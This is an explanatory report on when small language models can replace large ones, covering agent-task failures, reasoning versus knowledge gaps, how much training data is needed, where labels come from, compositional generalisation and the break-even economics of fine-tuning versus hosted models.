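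Small models also struggle to keep track of a long task. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026), in *Three Roles, One Model*, tested Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday tasks across nine connected apps. Without extra training, it completed 5.4% of 168 tasks. GPT-4o, an older but much stronger model, completed 48.8% in the benchmark's original evaluation.

Many of Qwen3-8B's failures had little to do with hard reasoning. It lost login details, sent requests in the wrong format or repeated the same mistake. The researchers then used the same model to summarise the conversation, keeping the important details, and to correct the agent's code. This solved about six more tasks and raised the score to 8.9%. Their hardware limited the model to 12,000 tokens at a time, which may have lowered its score. Another team measured an average of 15.0% for the same model under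 different conditions.

### Supplying facts

Extra reasoning brought VibeThinker close to a perfect score in maths, but not on a test of knowledge. Xu and colleagues had the model solve each problem 32 times, check the main claims in its own solutions and choose the best-supported answer. Its score rose from 94.3% to 97.1% on AIME 2026 and from 70.2% to 72.9% on GPQA Diamond, where it was still 19 points below Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers propose that a few billion parameters can hold a general method of reasoning, while broad factual knowledge needs far more.

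However, size only partly explains the gap on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3.5-4B scored 76.2%, higher than both VibeThinker and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. VibeThinker's starting model was built for programming and may have learned less science.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, tested more directly whether small models fail for lack of reasoning or lack of knowledge. They stopped Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models of up to 14 billion parameters partway through a chain of thought and had them continue from there eight times. If at least one continuation reached the right answer, the model could evidently still solve the problem. If none did, they took this as a likely sign that the model lacked the necessary knowledge.

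At points of the second kind in failed chains, they added one of three short texts before the model continued:

- a prompt to reconsider, such as "Wait, let me double-check";
- a relevant hint, written by a much larger model, that didn't give away the answer;
- a hint that belonged to a different problem.

The relevant hint helped far more than the prompt to reconsider, and the unrelated hint had almost no effect. Likely knowledge gaps were much more common in science than in maths. But a hint from a strong model can contain a useful idea as well as a fact, so some of these apparent knowledge gaps may be missing reasoning steps.

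Smaller models also made less use of the hints than larger ones did. Putting the facts in the prompt would probably have been enough for the restaurant questions, but this result suggests it may not be enough on harder problems, because the model also has to recognise how a fact applies.

Lee and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B to ask larger models for help while it reasoned. The larger models saw only its question and not the original problem, so it had to work out for itself what it was missing. The test covered 1,158 hard problems in maths, science, medicine and general knowledge, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of eight attempts was right:

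| Model and method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, able to ask but not trained to | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, one question to a larger model before it starts | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on examples of asking | 36.4% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-14B alone | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 56.9% |

The researchers had chosen problems that Qwen3-4B usually got wrong, which lowers its score and makes the improvement look larger. The trained model was also far less reliable on a single attempt, when it solved 16.9% of the problems, against 15.3% for an untrained Qwen3-8B. Asking a larger model one question at the start helped a good deal even without training, but the option to ask while reasoning helped little until the small model had learned when to ask and how to use the answer.

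## How much training data is needed, and where does it come from?

The amount of training data a model needs depends mostly on what it has already learned. The methods compared so far used between eight and about 800,000 examples. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) got strong results in maths by fine-tuning a general-purpose Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 or fewer hard problems with long chains of thought.

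| Method | Amount of data | What one example contains |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 8 examples, no training | A question, a few steps and the answer |
| Compositional fine-tuning, cities | 367,157 tokens | One or two short sentences |
| Compositional fine-tuning, restaurants | 581,379 tokens | One or two short sentences |
| Decomposer and solver, school maths | About 7,500 problems | A problem, sub-questions and worked steps |
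| *LIMO* | 817 problems | A hard problem and a long chain of thought |
| *s1* | 1,000 problems | A hard problem and a long chain of thought |
| DeepSeek-R1's students | About 800,000 examples | A question and a response, sometimes very long |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

A training example can be one sentence or several pages long. The city comparisons in Curie's training data average about 11 tokens each, while a chain of thought for a competition problem often has thousands. If the chains in *s1* averaged 4,000 tokens, its 1,000 examples would contain about eleven times as much text as all the city data used to train Curie.

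The tasks also differ in breadth. Curie learned to answer one kind of question about two attributes, whereas the problems in *s1* come from 50 fields of maths and science.

The model's prior knowledge probably matters most. Curie had more training data for restaurants than for cities but scored 21 points lower on restaurants, largely because it had to learn every price and distance from scratch. Ye and colleagues tested the effect of prior knowledge by training Qwen 1.5 on their 817 examples. Qwen 1.5 is an older model of the same size as Qwen 2.5, pretrained on less maths text, of lower quality. It reached 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for Qwen 2.5. Even before this training, Qwen 2.5 had scored 16.5%.

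### Can 1,000 examples be enough?

Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a chain of thought and an answer for each. They took 384 training examples directly from collections they trusted. To choose the rest, they removed badly formatted items and every question that a 7- or 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve, which left 24,496. They then repeatedly picked a field at random and drew a question from it, favouring those with long chains of thought.

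They compared the result with other ways of choosing the data:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 examples, chosen at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 examples, chosen only for variety | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| 1,000 examples, chosen as above | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

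The full set was not clearly better than the chosen 1,000. Their scores on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, differ by a single problem. With so few problems, the AIME scores also give only a rough idea of how much careful selection helps.

Training on the small set took 7 GPU hours instead of 394, but the teacher model, Gemini, still had to answer all 59,000 questions first. The researchers could only measure the length of a chain after Gemini had written it.

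The model's best AIME score, 56.7%, also depended on an intervention at test time. When the model was about to end its chain of thought, the researchers blocked the end marker and added "Wait", which often led it to check its work. In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then changed its answer to three.

Ye and colleagues were even more selective. From tens of millions of candidate problems, they kept 817 that strong reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, often got wrong. The solutions came from official answer keys, human experts and several models, and the researchers looked for ones that explained the difficult steps in detail and checked intermediate results. They then compared their data with two much larger public collections, using the same starting model:

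| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 79.4% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath, 100,000 examples | 6.5% | 59.2% | 32.3% |
| OpenThoughts, 114,000 examples | 50.2% | 80.6% | 58.3% |
| *LIMO*, 817 examples | 57.1% | 94.8% | 72.8% |

Training on NuminaMath made the model worse, which Ye and colleagues attribute to its uncurated solutions. In a separate test of solution quality, they sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five grades. A model trained on the best grade scored about 15 points higher on AIME than one trained on the worst. Harder problems also helped. Training on 500 past AIME problems instead of 500 easy ones raised the AIME score by 16 points to 51.5%, though past AIME problems are also the most similar to the test.

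Both teams believe the model had already learned to reason during pretraining, and that a few good examples were enough to get it to use that ability. That would explain why so little data worked. It also means the result doesn't carry over to tasks where the model lacks the necessary knowledge. For example, 1,000 maths solutions could not have taught Curie how far away a restaurant in Toronto was.

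More data still helps, even in maths. DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, and Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could match that. Results for 1.5-billion-parameter students suggest that small models need the extra data more.

Careful selection can also reduce the data needed for reinforcement learning. *LIMR* (2025) reports that training on 1,389 selected problems worked at least as well as training on the full set of 8,523. Each problem needs only a correct final answer, because the model writes the solutions itself.

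### Four sources of labels

Sub-task training needs a correct output, or *label*, for each sub-task. The cheapest way to produce labels is to fill templates from a database. Bursztyn and colleagues needed only a table of temperatures and populations, since a program can compare two numbers and write the answer. About 100 training cities gave them 63,000 possible decisions. The labels are as accurate as the database, but the questions follow a few set patterns. The researchers did not test wordings outside their templates, such as a real customer might use: "I burn easily, and last year's heatwave nearly finished me."

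A program can also derive labels from answers that already exist. For DTS-SQL, Pourreza and Rafiei took the table names for schema linking directly from the reference queries. This costs almost nothing, but any mistake in a query passes into its label, which is a serious risk with BIRD because many of its reference queries are wrong.

People can write the labels, as they did for the solutions to the school maths problems. Human labelling is the obvious choice when the correct output depends on judgement, such as whether a customer is repeating an old complaint. It is slow, so it best suits small sets, such as the roughly 40 to 100 examples per task used for the policy checks in *SCOPE*.

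The last option is to have a large model write the steps and keep only those that lead to the right final answer, as Bursztyn and colleagues did for the sports questions. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, the teams that tried to reproduce DeepSeek's small models mostly worked this way, using checked reasoning chains from R1 on maths and programming problems.

This filter works best when a wrong chain is unlikely to produce the right answer. A model that makes a mistake in a long calculation will rarely arrive at the correct three-digit number. On yes-or-no questions like the sports ones, many faulty chains reach the right answer by chance, so they pass the filter and the student learns their errors.

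Wrong answers in the training data do less harm when the aim is to teach a way of reasoning rather than facts. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept incorrect solutions, and by their own check only 53.6% of their 1,000 solutions were correct. The model still improved greatly, presumably because it already knew the maths and was learning to write long, careful chains of reasoning. The same error rate would do serious damage in compositional fine-tuning, where the labels include the facts the model has to learn.

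### Are examples of the parts enough?

Labels for single steps are usually easier to collect than examples of the whole task, but Curie mostly couldn't learn the steps separately and combine them by itself. It did far worse in both domains when its training included no whole decisions.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied this with 25 functions that change a piece of text. One removes repeated letters, so "tiheass" becomes "tiheas", and another reverses the text, which would turn that into "saehit". The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so a model could know what they did only from training. Llama 3.1 8B first learned all 25 separately, from about 116,000 worked examples. The researchers then continued the training in different ways and tested the model on combinations of functions that it had never seen combined:

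| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The model trained only on single functions got about 90% of single-function problems right, but on problems with three functions, it usually ignored all but one or got their order wrong. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, it no longer ignored any, and most of its remaining errors came from applying a single function incorrectly.

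The skill of combining even carried over to another task, reaching a target number by doing arithmetic with three given numbers. Practice on pairs of text functions raised the score on this task from about 17% to 35%, but only if the model had already learned the basic arithmetic task.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that skills transfer much better from multi-step problems to single steps than the reverse. In one of their tasks, a model edits a list. A single step might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A longer problem might then delete position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Training on single steps improved single steps but hardly helped with long sequences, while training on sequences improved both. A small test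 on requests that required several tool calls showed the same pattern.

They explain this with a bound on the probability that the whole task fails:

> probability of failure ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single steps like those in the training data. C is larger when the situations that come up partway through a long task are rare in that data. For example, a model that has only edited fresh, tidy lists may do badly on a list that it has already changed ten times. For a task of T steps, C is normally at least T, so with a 1% error rate and 20 steps, the bound is normally at least 20%, and it can be too high to guarantee anything. Conversely, a model that gets whole sequences right must also get their first steps right.

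Writing out the steps makes single-step data more useful. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Qwen3-4B to apply operations such as "reverse" and "duplicate" to a row of symbols. One version wrote the result after every operation along with a list of the operations still to do, and the other gave only the final answer. The amounts of data below contain about the same number of steps:

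| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 one-step examples, steps written out | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 5,000 one-step examples, answer only | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 1,660 three-step examples, steps written out | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 1,660 three-step examples, answer only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

A model that writes out its steps can learn a fair amount from single-step examples alone, while one that answers directly, as Curie did, learns almost nothing from them. Including short sequences in the training data helped both. The first model's accuracy fell more steeply on long tasks than ordinary accumulation of errors would explain. If nine steps were like three independent runs of three, it would score about 77% (0.918³), but it scored 22%. Long sequences probably create situations that the single-step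 examples never showed, as He and colleagues' bound would predict.

Liang and colleagues also worked out how the need for data grows with the length of the task. For a model that writes its steps, the part of their error bound that comes from having limited data is proportional to

> √(T / n)

where T is the number of steps and n the number of examples per sub-task. A task with twice as many steps therefore needs about twice as many examples of each sub-task to keep this term the same, and halving the term takes four times as many. More examples don't remove the errors that even the best available model would make, and those can still add up from step to step.

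### How many whole examples does it take?

A few hundred training examples may be enough if solving them requires combining steps. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) had models write programs that transform coloured grids. They counted a two-step problem as solved if at least one of 64 attempts was right. Raising the number of one-step examples from 550 to 1,000 left the success rate on two-step problems at 2.2% or less. Adding up to 250 examples that required both steps raised it steadily from 0% to 33.6%.

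The models learned almost nothing from two-step examples that could be solved in one step. For example, flipping a grid left to right and then top to bottom is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so a model can solve that problem without learning to combine two operations. When Ma and Anand kept the total at 100 examples but let 77% of them have such shortcuts, the success rate fell to 3.6%. A travel dataset would have a similar flaw if the warmer city were also the larger one in every question, because a model could learn to pick the larger city without using the weather.

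Researchers disagree about which kind of training teaches a model to combine skills. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, reinforcement learning on pairs of skills worked, while fine-tuning on solutions to the same problems barely did. But Ma and Anand found that reinforcement learning achieved nothing unless the earlier fine-tuning had included two-step examples. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports the same for chains of algebra problems and notes the conflict with Yuan and colleagues.

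The models' starting points may explain part of this, because reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to build on. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some two-function problems, whereas Ma and Anand's solved none of the two-step problems before it had seen examples. Before choosing a method, an engineer can check whether a model ever succeeds by letting it attempt a few dozen whole tasks many times each.

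All these studies support including some combined examples in the training. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) adds that short combinations can teach a missing skill better than long ones. Compositional fine-tuning already includes whole decisions, so its sub-task data supplements whole-task examples rather than replacing them.

### Access to a teacher's reasoning

Muennighoff and colleagues first built their dataset with Gemini's chains of thought, which Google's API returned at the time along with the answers. They later replaced these with chains from DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and the model they trained on them performed better. As of late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic don't show users their models' raw reasoning, so outsiders can't copy it into a training set, but anyone who runs an open reasoning model can save all of its reasoning.

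Hidden reasoning is less of an obstacle for sub-task training, because the labels are short outputs that a developer can request directly. A large model's visible answer can include the sub-questions for a maths problem or identify which of two complaints came first. The developer needs a way to check each label, but doesn't need to know how the model reached it.

Contracts can be a tighter limit on training data. In 2025 the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models. A model that only recommends restaurants is unlikely to compete with ChatGPT, but a general reasoning model might. A company should check the current terms before it collects any data. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that explicitly allows distillation. Labels from a company's own database or staff avoid these restrictions.

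## What does each option cost per query, and when does training pay for itself?

Training a small model pays for itself when it replaces an expensive model on a task with many queries. In 2022, it could pay for itself after roughly 14,000 questions. By late 2026, some hosted models had become so cheap that breaking even could take tens of millions of queries, or never happen, unless the trained model was also faster or more accurate.

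### The break-even formula

The *break-even volume* is the number of queries after which the savings have repaid the cost of training:

> break-even volume = fixed cost / (cost of a prompted query − cost of a query to the trained model)

The fixed cost covers labels, training, testing and upkeep. Only the amount above the cost of prompting counts, because preparing a prompt also takes work. *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data* (Shum, Diao and Zhang, 2023) points out that the order, difficulty, variety and style of the worked examples all affect accuracy. On one symbolic task, accuracy varied by up to 28.2% depending on who had written the examples.

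Computing time is usually a small part of the fixed cost, and labels and people's time normally cost far more. In *MELABenchv1* (2025), a comparison of fine-tuned and prompted models on Maltese, training the smallest model took about as many arithmetic operations as running a million queries on it, which costs little for a model that small.

The cost of a query is

> number of calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

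The output includes any hidden reasoning.

Each factor can change the cost a great deal. For example, *self-consistency* asks the model the same question many times and keeps the most common answer. Shum and colleagues used 40 calls per question, which raised a GPT-3 model's score on GSM8K from 46.9% to 58.2% at around 40 times the cost.

The cost per query also depends on how much the model reasons. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, with low reasoning effort, cost 13 cents per task and scored 52.1% on a set of finance and law tasks. Very high effort raised the cost to 52 cents but the score only to 55.4%. Noeri sells specialised models that compete with Opus, so its figures call for some caution. But a company considering training a small model to save money should first try the low setting.

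### The travel questions in 2022

Bursztyn and colleagues called DaVinci twice per question, with a 625-token prompt each time. At 6 cents per thousand tokens, the 1,250 tokens cost 7.5 cents. They estimated that the fine-tuned Curie cost about a fiftieth of that, or 0.15 cents, so each question sent to Curie instead saved about 7.35 cents.

No fixed cost is reported, so we assume $1,000, mostly for somebody's time, since a program produced the labels from a table. Training then pays for itself after $1,000 / $0.0735, or about 13,600 questions.

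This sum was out of date before the paper appeared. On 1 September 2022 OpenAI cut DaVinci's price to 2 cents per thousand tokens, but left the price of fine-tuned models unchanged, according to its notice *The OpenAI API is now more affordable*. Half a year later it released gpt-3.5-turbo at a tenth of the price of the best GPT-3 model, as the developer Simon Willison noted in *OpenAI: Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*. The table repeats the calculation with each new price and keeps Curie at 0.15 cents per question:

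| Prompted model | Price per 1,000 input tokens | Cost per question | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci, before September 2022 | 6 cents | 7.5 cents | 13,600 |
| DaVinci, from September 2022 | 2 cents | 2.5 cents | 42,600 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, March 2023 | 0.2 cents | 0.25 cents | 1 million |
| GPT-6 Luna, late 2026 | 0.01 cents | 0.0125 cents | Never |

In the last row, the prompted model costs less per question than the fine-tuned Curie did, so fine-tuning saves nothing to offset the $1,000. Even *davinci-002*, OpenAI's official replacement for Curie and DaVinci, has a list price of $2 per million tokens, a thirtieth of DaVinci's price in early 2022.

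The 0.15 cents for Curie is probably too high. Before the price cut, fine-tuned models cost twice as much as ordinary ones, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is reducing the price of the GPT-3 API*. Fine-tuned Curie therefore cost 1.2 cents per thousand tokens, so 0.15 cents would buy 125 tokens, several times the length of a travel question. With a more realistic 20 tokens, the first row hardly changes (13,400 instead of 13,600), because the saving can't exceed the 7.5 cents that DaVinci cost. The third row falls from 1 million to about 440,000.

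Counting both calls may also overstate the cost of prompting. Presumably one call wrote the chain of thought and the other scored the two city names. A travel service that needed only the answer could make a single call, which would roughly double every break-even volume.

### Sorting survey answers at Walmart

The travel calculation relies on an assumed fixed cost and nearly free labels. *Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, October 2026) gives figures for both options on a real business task, sorting written answers to a Walmart survey into 16 topics. It compares GPT-3.5 with a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 21,000 labelled answers and checked on another 9,000. The study did not split the task into sub-tasks, so it tests only specialisation.

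The researchers estimated the cost of human labelling at about $11,000, which comes to 37 cents per answer. The last column shows how many answers the company would have to process before RoBERTa had repaid that sum:

| Method | F1 | Cost per 10,000 answers | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 79 | $16.00 | 6.9 million |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | 79 | $44.00 | 2.5 million |
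| GPT-3.5, 20 survey answers per request | 82 | $4.80 | 22.9 million |
| RoBERTa, trained | 96 | Well under $1 | |

The third method saves money by sending the instructions and examples once for every 20 answers, though about 4% of the requests failed. The break-even volumes treat RoBERTa's running cost as zero because it produced all 10,000 answers in 12 minutes on one inexpensive GPU. GPT-3.5 took about six hours when answering one at a time.

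Few companies have 23 million survey answers, so training would have been a poor investment if it only saved on running costs. But mistakes cost money too, and the best GPT-3.5 set-up reached an F1 of only 83. If F1 roughly equals the share of answers put in the right category, and correcting a wrong one costs the same 37 cents as a label, then RoBERTa's 13-point lead is worth about 4.8 cents per answer. That is a hundred times what the batched GPT-3.5 cost to run, and it lowers the break-even point from 23 million answers to about 230,000.

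A current model would probably narrow the accuracy gap. Mathur and colleagues examined 100 answers that RoBERTa had classified correctly and GPT-3.5 hadn't. In 42 of them, GPT-3.5 had chosen too general a topic. For example, it labeled a request for information about working hours "communicate" instead of "shifts". Clearer definitions in the prompt might fix some of these errors.

Using both models gave the best result. RoBERTa classified everything, and GPT-3.5 was used only when RoBERTa's confidence was below 0.5. This raised F1 to 97.5 and cost 4.4% as much to run as GPT-3.5 alone, but it still required the $11,000 for labels.

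### The same sum at late-2026 prices

For a calculation with current prices, imagine a travel service whose prompt has 2,000 tokens of standing instructions and 100 tokens from the customer. The model writes 500 tokens of reasoning and answer. These are the costs per query for three models on OpenAI's price list:

| Hosted model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per query | With cached instructions |
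|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, a large reasoning model | $10 / $50 | 4.6 cents | 2.8 cents |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | 0.92 cents | 0.56 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.046 cents | 0.028 cents |

The last column assumes *prompt caching*, in which the provider stores its processing of the standing instructions and charges a tenth of the normal input price to reuse it. This removes much of the cost disadvantage of long prompts, and most of the remaining bill is for output.

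Next, suppose the service trains a small model that answers directly and runs it on a rented GPU for $2 an hour, or $1,460 a month. Let the fixed cost be $20,000, made up of $11,000 for labels, as at Walmart, and $9,000 for training, testing and a year's upkeep. These are assumptions, and a company should substitute its own figures. The GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so the time to break-even is

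> months to break-even = fixed cost / (monthly bill for the hosted model − monthly GPU rent)

| Queries per month | Replacing Astra | Replacing Sol | Replacing Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 15 months | Never | Never |
| 1 million | 3 weeks | 5 months | Never |
| 10 million | 2 days | 11 days | 15 months |

"Never" means that the hosted model costs less than the GPU alone. A million queries to Luna, for example, cost $280. Whether training pays for itself therefore depends heavily on which hosted model it replaces. At a million queries a month, there is no financial reason to train a model if Luna answers the questions well enough, but training pays for itself within a month if only Astra does.

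### Idle hardware

Airbnb found a similar threshold in practice. Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, describe a classifier that checks content for violations of its pricing and payment rules. The company fine-tuned a Gemma 4 model with 2 billion effective parameters on hundreds of thousands of examples. F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.90, about the same as the best large models.

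At thousands of requests a minute, the large models cost roughly a hundred times as much as the single GPU that ran the small model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were cheaper below about 15 to 30 requests a minute, or 0.7 to 1.3 million a month if requests arrive around the clock. Gibson and Elmalaha compare only running costs. At Walmart's 37 cents per label, labeling 200,000 training examples would cost about $73,000, although a company like Airbnb may already have labels from its earlier decisions.

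Large models were too slow for this check, which has to finish within 200 milliseconds because it holds up publication, so they were ruled out regardless of cost. The small model typically took 35 milliseconds, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 took about 900 even with little reasoning.

Buying the hardware instead of renting it reduces the cost of idle time but doesn't eliminate it. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates that Magistral Small, an open model running on a $2,000 graphics card, breaks even with commercial models after 0.4 to 3 months. The estimate appears to assume that the owner uses the card's full assumed capacity of 95 million tokens a month, which corresponds to running at full speed for eight hours a day on 22 days. At a tenth of that use, break-even would take about ten times as long, between four months and two and a half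 years. The estimate also excludes the cost of fine-tuning, and without fine-tuning the model scored about 12% below GPT-5.

### Discounts for repeated prompts

Caching makes input tokens cheaper, so training a model to remove them can become a bad investment. *TRACER* (2026) trains a model to decide which earlier tool results an AI agent should keep in its prompt. Training cost $2,800, and the model removed about 39,000 input tokens from each session. At $3 per million tokens, that saves 11.7 cents per session, so a company with 1,000 sessions a day breaks even after 24 days. If caching lowers the effective price to $1.70, breaking even takes 42 days.

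But much of an agent's prompt repeats from one call to the next, so it may already be cached. Anthropic charges $0.10 per million cached tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If all the removed tokens had been cached at that price, each session would save only 0.4 cents, and breaking even would take almost two years. The *TRACER* calculation also leaves out the cost of retries, integration, maintenance and the calls that summarise tool results, and any change in how often the agent succeeds.

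Caching works best with steady traffic. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, and storing a prompt costs 1.25 times the normal input price, so caching saves money after one reuse. Storing it for an hour costs twice the normal price, so saving money takes two reuses. A service that gets one question every ten minutes gains nothing from the five-minute cache. Airbnb's comparison assumed that 71% of input tokens came from the cache, more than Gibson and Elmalaha saw in practice.

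Queries that don't need an immediate answer can cost even less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a 50% discount for jobs sent in batches, and Anthropic lets customers combine its batch and caching discounts. If a travel service could also halve its cached price for Sol by batching, training would take 15 months to pay for itself at a million queries a month, instead of 5.

### Surcharges on fine-tuned models

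A company can avoid idle hardware by letting a provider host its fine-tuned model, but it then pays a higher price per token or a standing fee. After the price cut in September 2022, OpenAI's fine-tuned models went from twice the ordinary price to between four and six times that price, according to VentureBeat. One possible reason is that all customers could share one copy of an ordinary GPT-3 model, whereas each fine-tuned model needed its own. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Legacy Pricing* lists an hourly hosting fee for the same models and no surcharge per token. For Babbage, a model smaller than Curie, the fee was 8 cents an hour, or about $58 a month even if nobody used it.

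By late 2026 OpenAI had closed fine-tuning to new users, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Existing customers could still train models for some months and use them until OpenAI retired the base models. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 cost $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, which was more than the much newer GPT-6 Sol cost.

The fine-tuned model could still be cheaper per query, because it needs neither the standing instructions nor the written reasoning. A travel question with 100 input tokens and 5 output tokens would cost 0.036 cents, compared with 0.56 cents for Sol. Luna would cost even less, 0.028 cents, with its full instructions and 500 output tokens.

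Training itself was cheap, at $25 per million tokens. One pass through all the city data that Bursztyn and colleagues used would cost about $9.

### Better prompts as a rival to training

Before paying for labels, a company can try improving a cheaper model's prompt. Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, did this on a banking benchmark, adapting the instructions to each model because the same prompt can cause different failures in different models. One set-up also passed difficult situations to a larger model. The results exclude developers' time, and the method needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones.

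If prompting alone cuts the cost per query to 7% of Astra's, training can save at most that 7%, so it needs at least 14 times as many queries to break even. Ignoring the cost of the GPU, a fixed cost of $20,000 takes about 700,000 queries to recover if the trained model replaces Astra at 2.8 cents per query, and more than 10 million if it replaces the cheaper prompted system.

Decomposed prompts in *SCOPE* and a small assistant in *Delegent* already reduce costs, so training has to save more to pay for itself. Training a decomposer saves less than replacing the large model entirely, since it cut the total cost by only 17% to 40% in the *Divide-or-Conquer?* tests.

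### Falling prices

All these calculations assume that prices stay the same while the savings accumulate. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents per question.

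Falling prices put a ceiling on what training can ever save. If the price of an equally good prompted model falls by a factor of k each year and traffic stays constant, then

> all future savings ≤ today's monthly bill × 12 / ln(k)

For k = 13, replacing the large model can save at most 4.7 months of today's bill. A company that now spends $5,600 a month on the large model could therefore never save more than about $26,000, even if the small model cost nothing to run.

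Other estimates of the price decline are much lower. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and found that the price for a given quality falls about 70% a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built an index from the list prices of hundreds of models and estimated a decline of about 40% a year, with wide uncertainty.

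The last column below applies each rate to the service with a million queries a month that replaces Sol, keeping the GPU rent constant:

| Estimate | Price fall per year | Ceiling on savings, in months of today's bill | Time to repay $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant prices | 0% | None | 5 months |
| Zhu | 40% | 24 | 6 months |
| Zhang and colleagues | 70% | 10 | 9 months |
| Roodman and Bye | 92% | 4.7 | Never |

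At the fastest rate, the total saving peaks at about $10,000 after half a year. After that, the hosted model would cost less than the GPU.

The estimates differ partly because Roodman and Bye track the lowest price for reaching a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. The highest rate probably overstates the risk from falling prices for tasks that suit a small model. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after models first reach a level of performance, and that two years later the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. Large models have been able to compare cities and sort survey answers for years. At the slower rate, the most that training could save is nearly eight months of today's bill.

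A company also gets these savings only if it keeps switching models. Zhu found that the price of any one model hardly changes, so nearly all of the decline comes from new models that offer more for a similar price. Each switch means testing the new model and perhaps rewriting the prompt, and a newer model with cheaper tokens may use more of them. Zhu's index didn't fall between January and July 2026, and the data didn't establish any fall in the price per completed task.

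Hosted models don't last long either. Zhang and colleagues found that developers stop serving a version after a median of 16 months, which forces even satisfied customers to switch. A company that runs an open model on its own hardware can keep it indefinitely. When a better small model appears, the company can train it on the same labels, so it has to repeat the labeling, the largest part of the fixed cost, only if the task changes.
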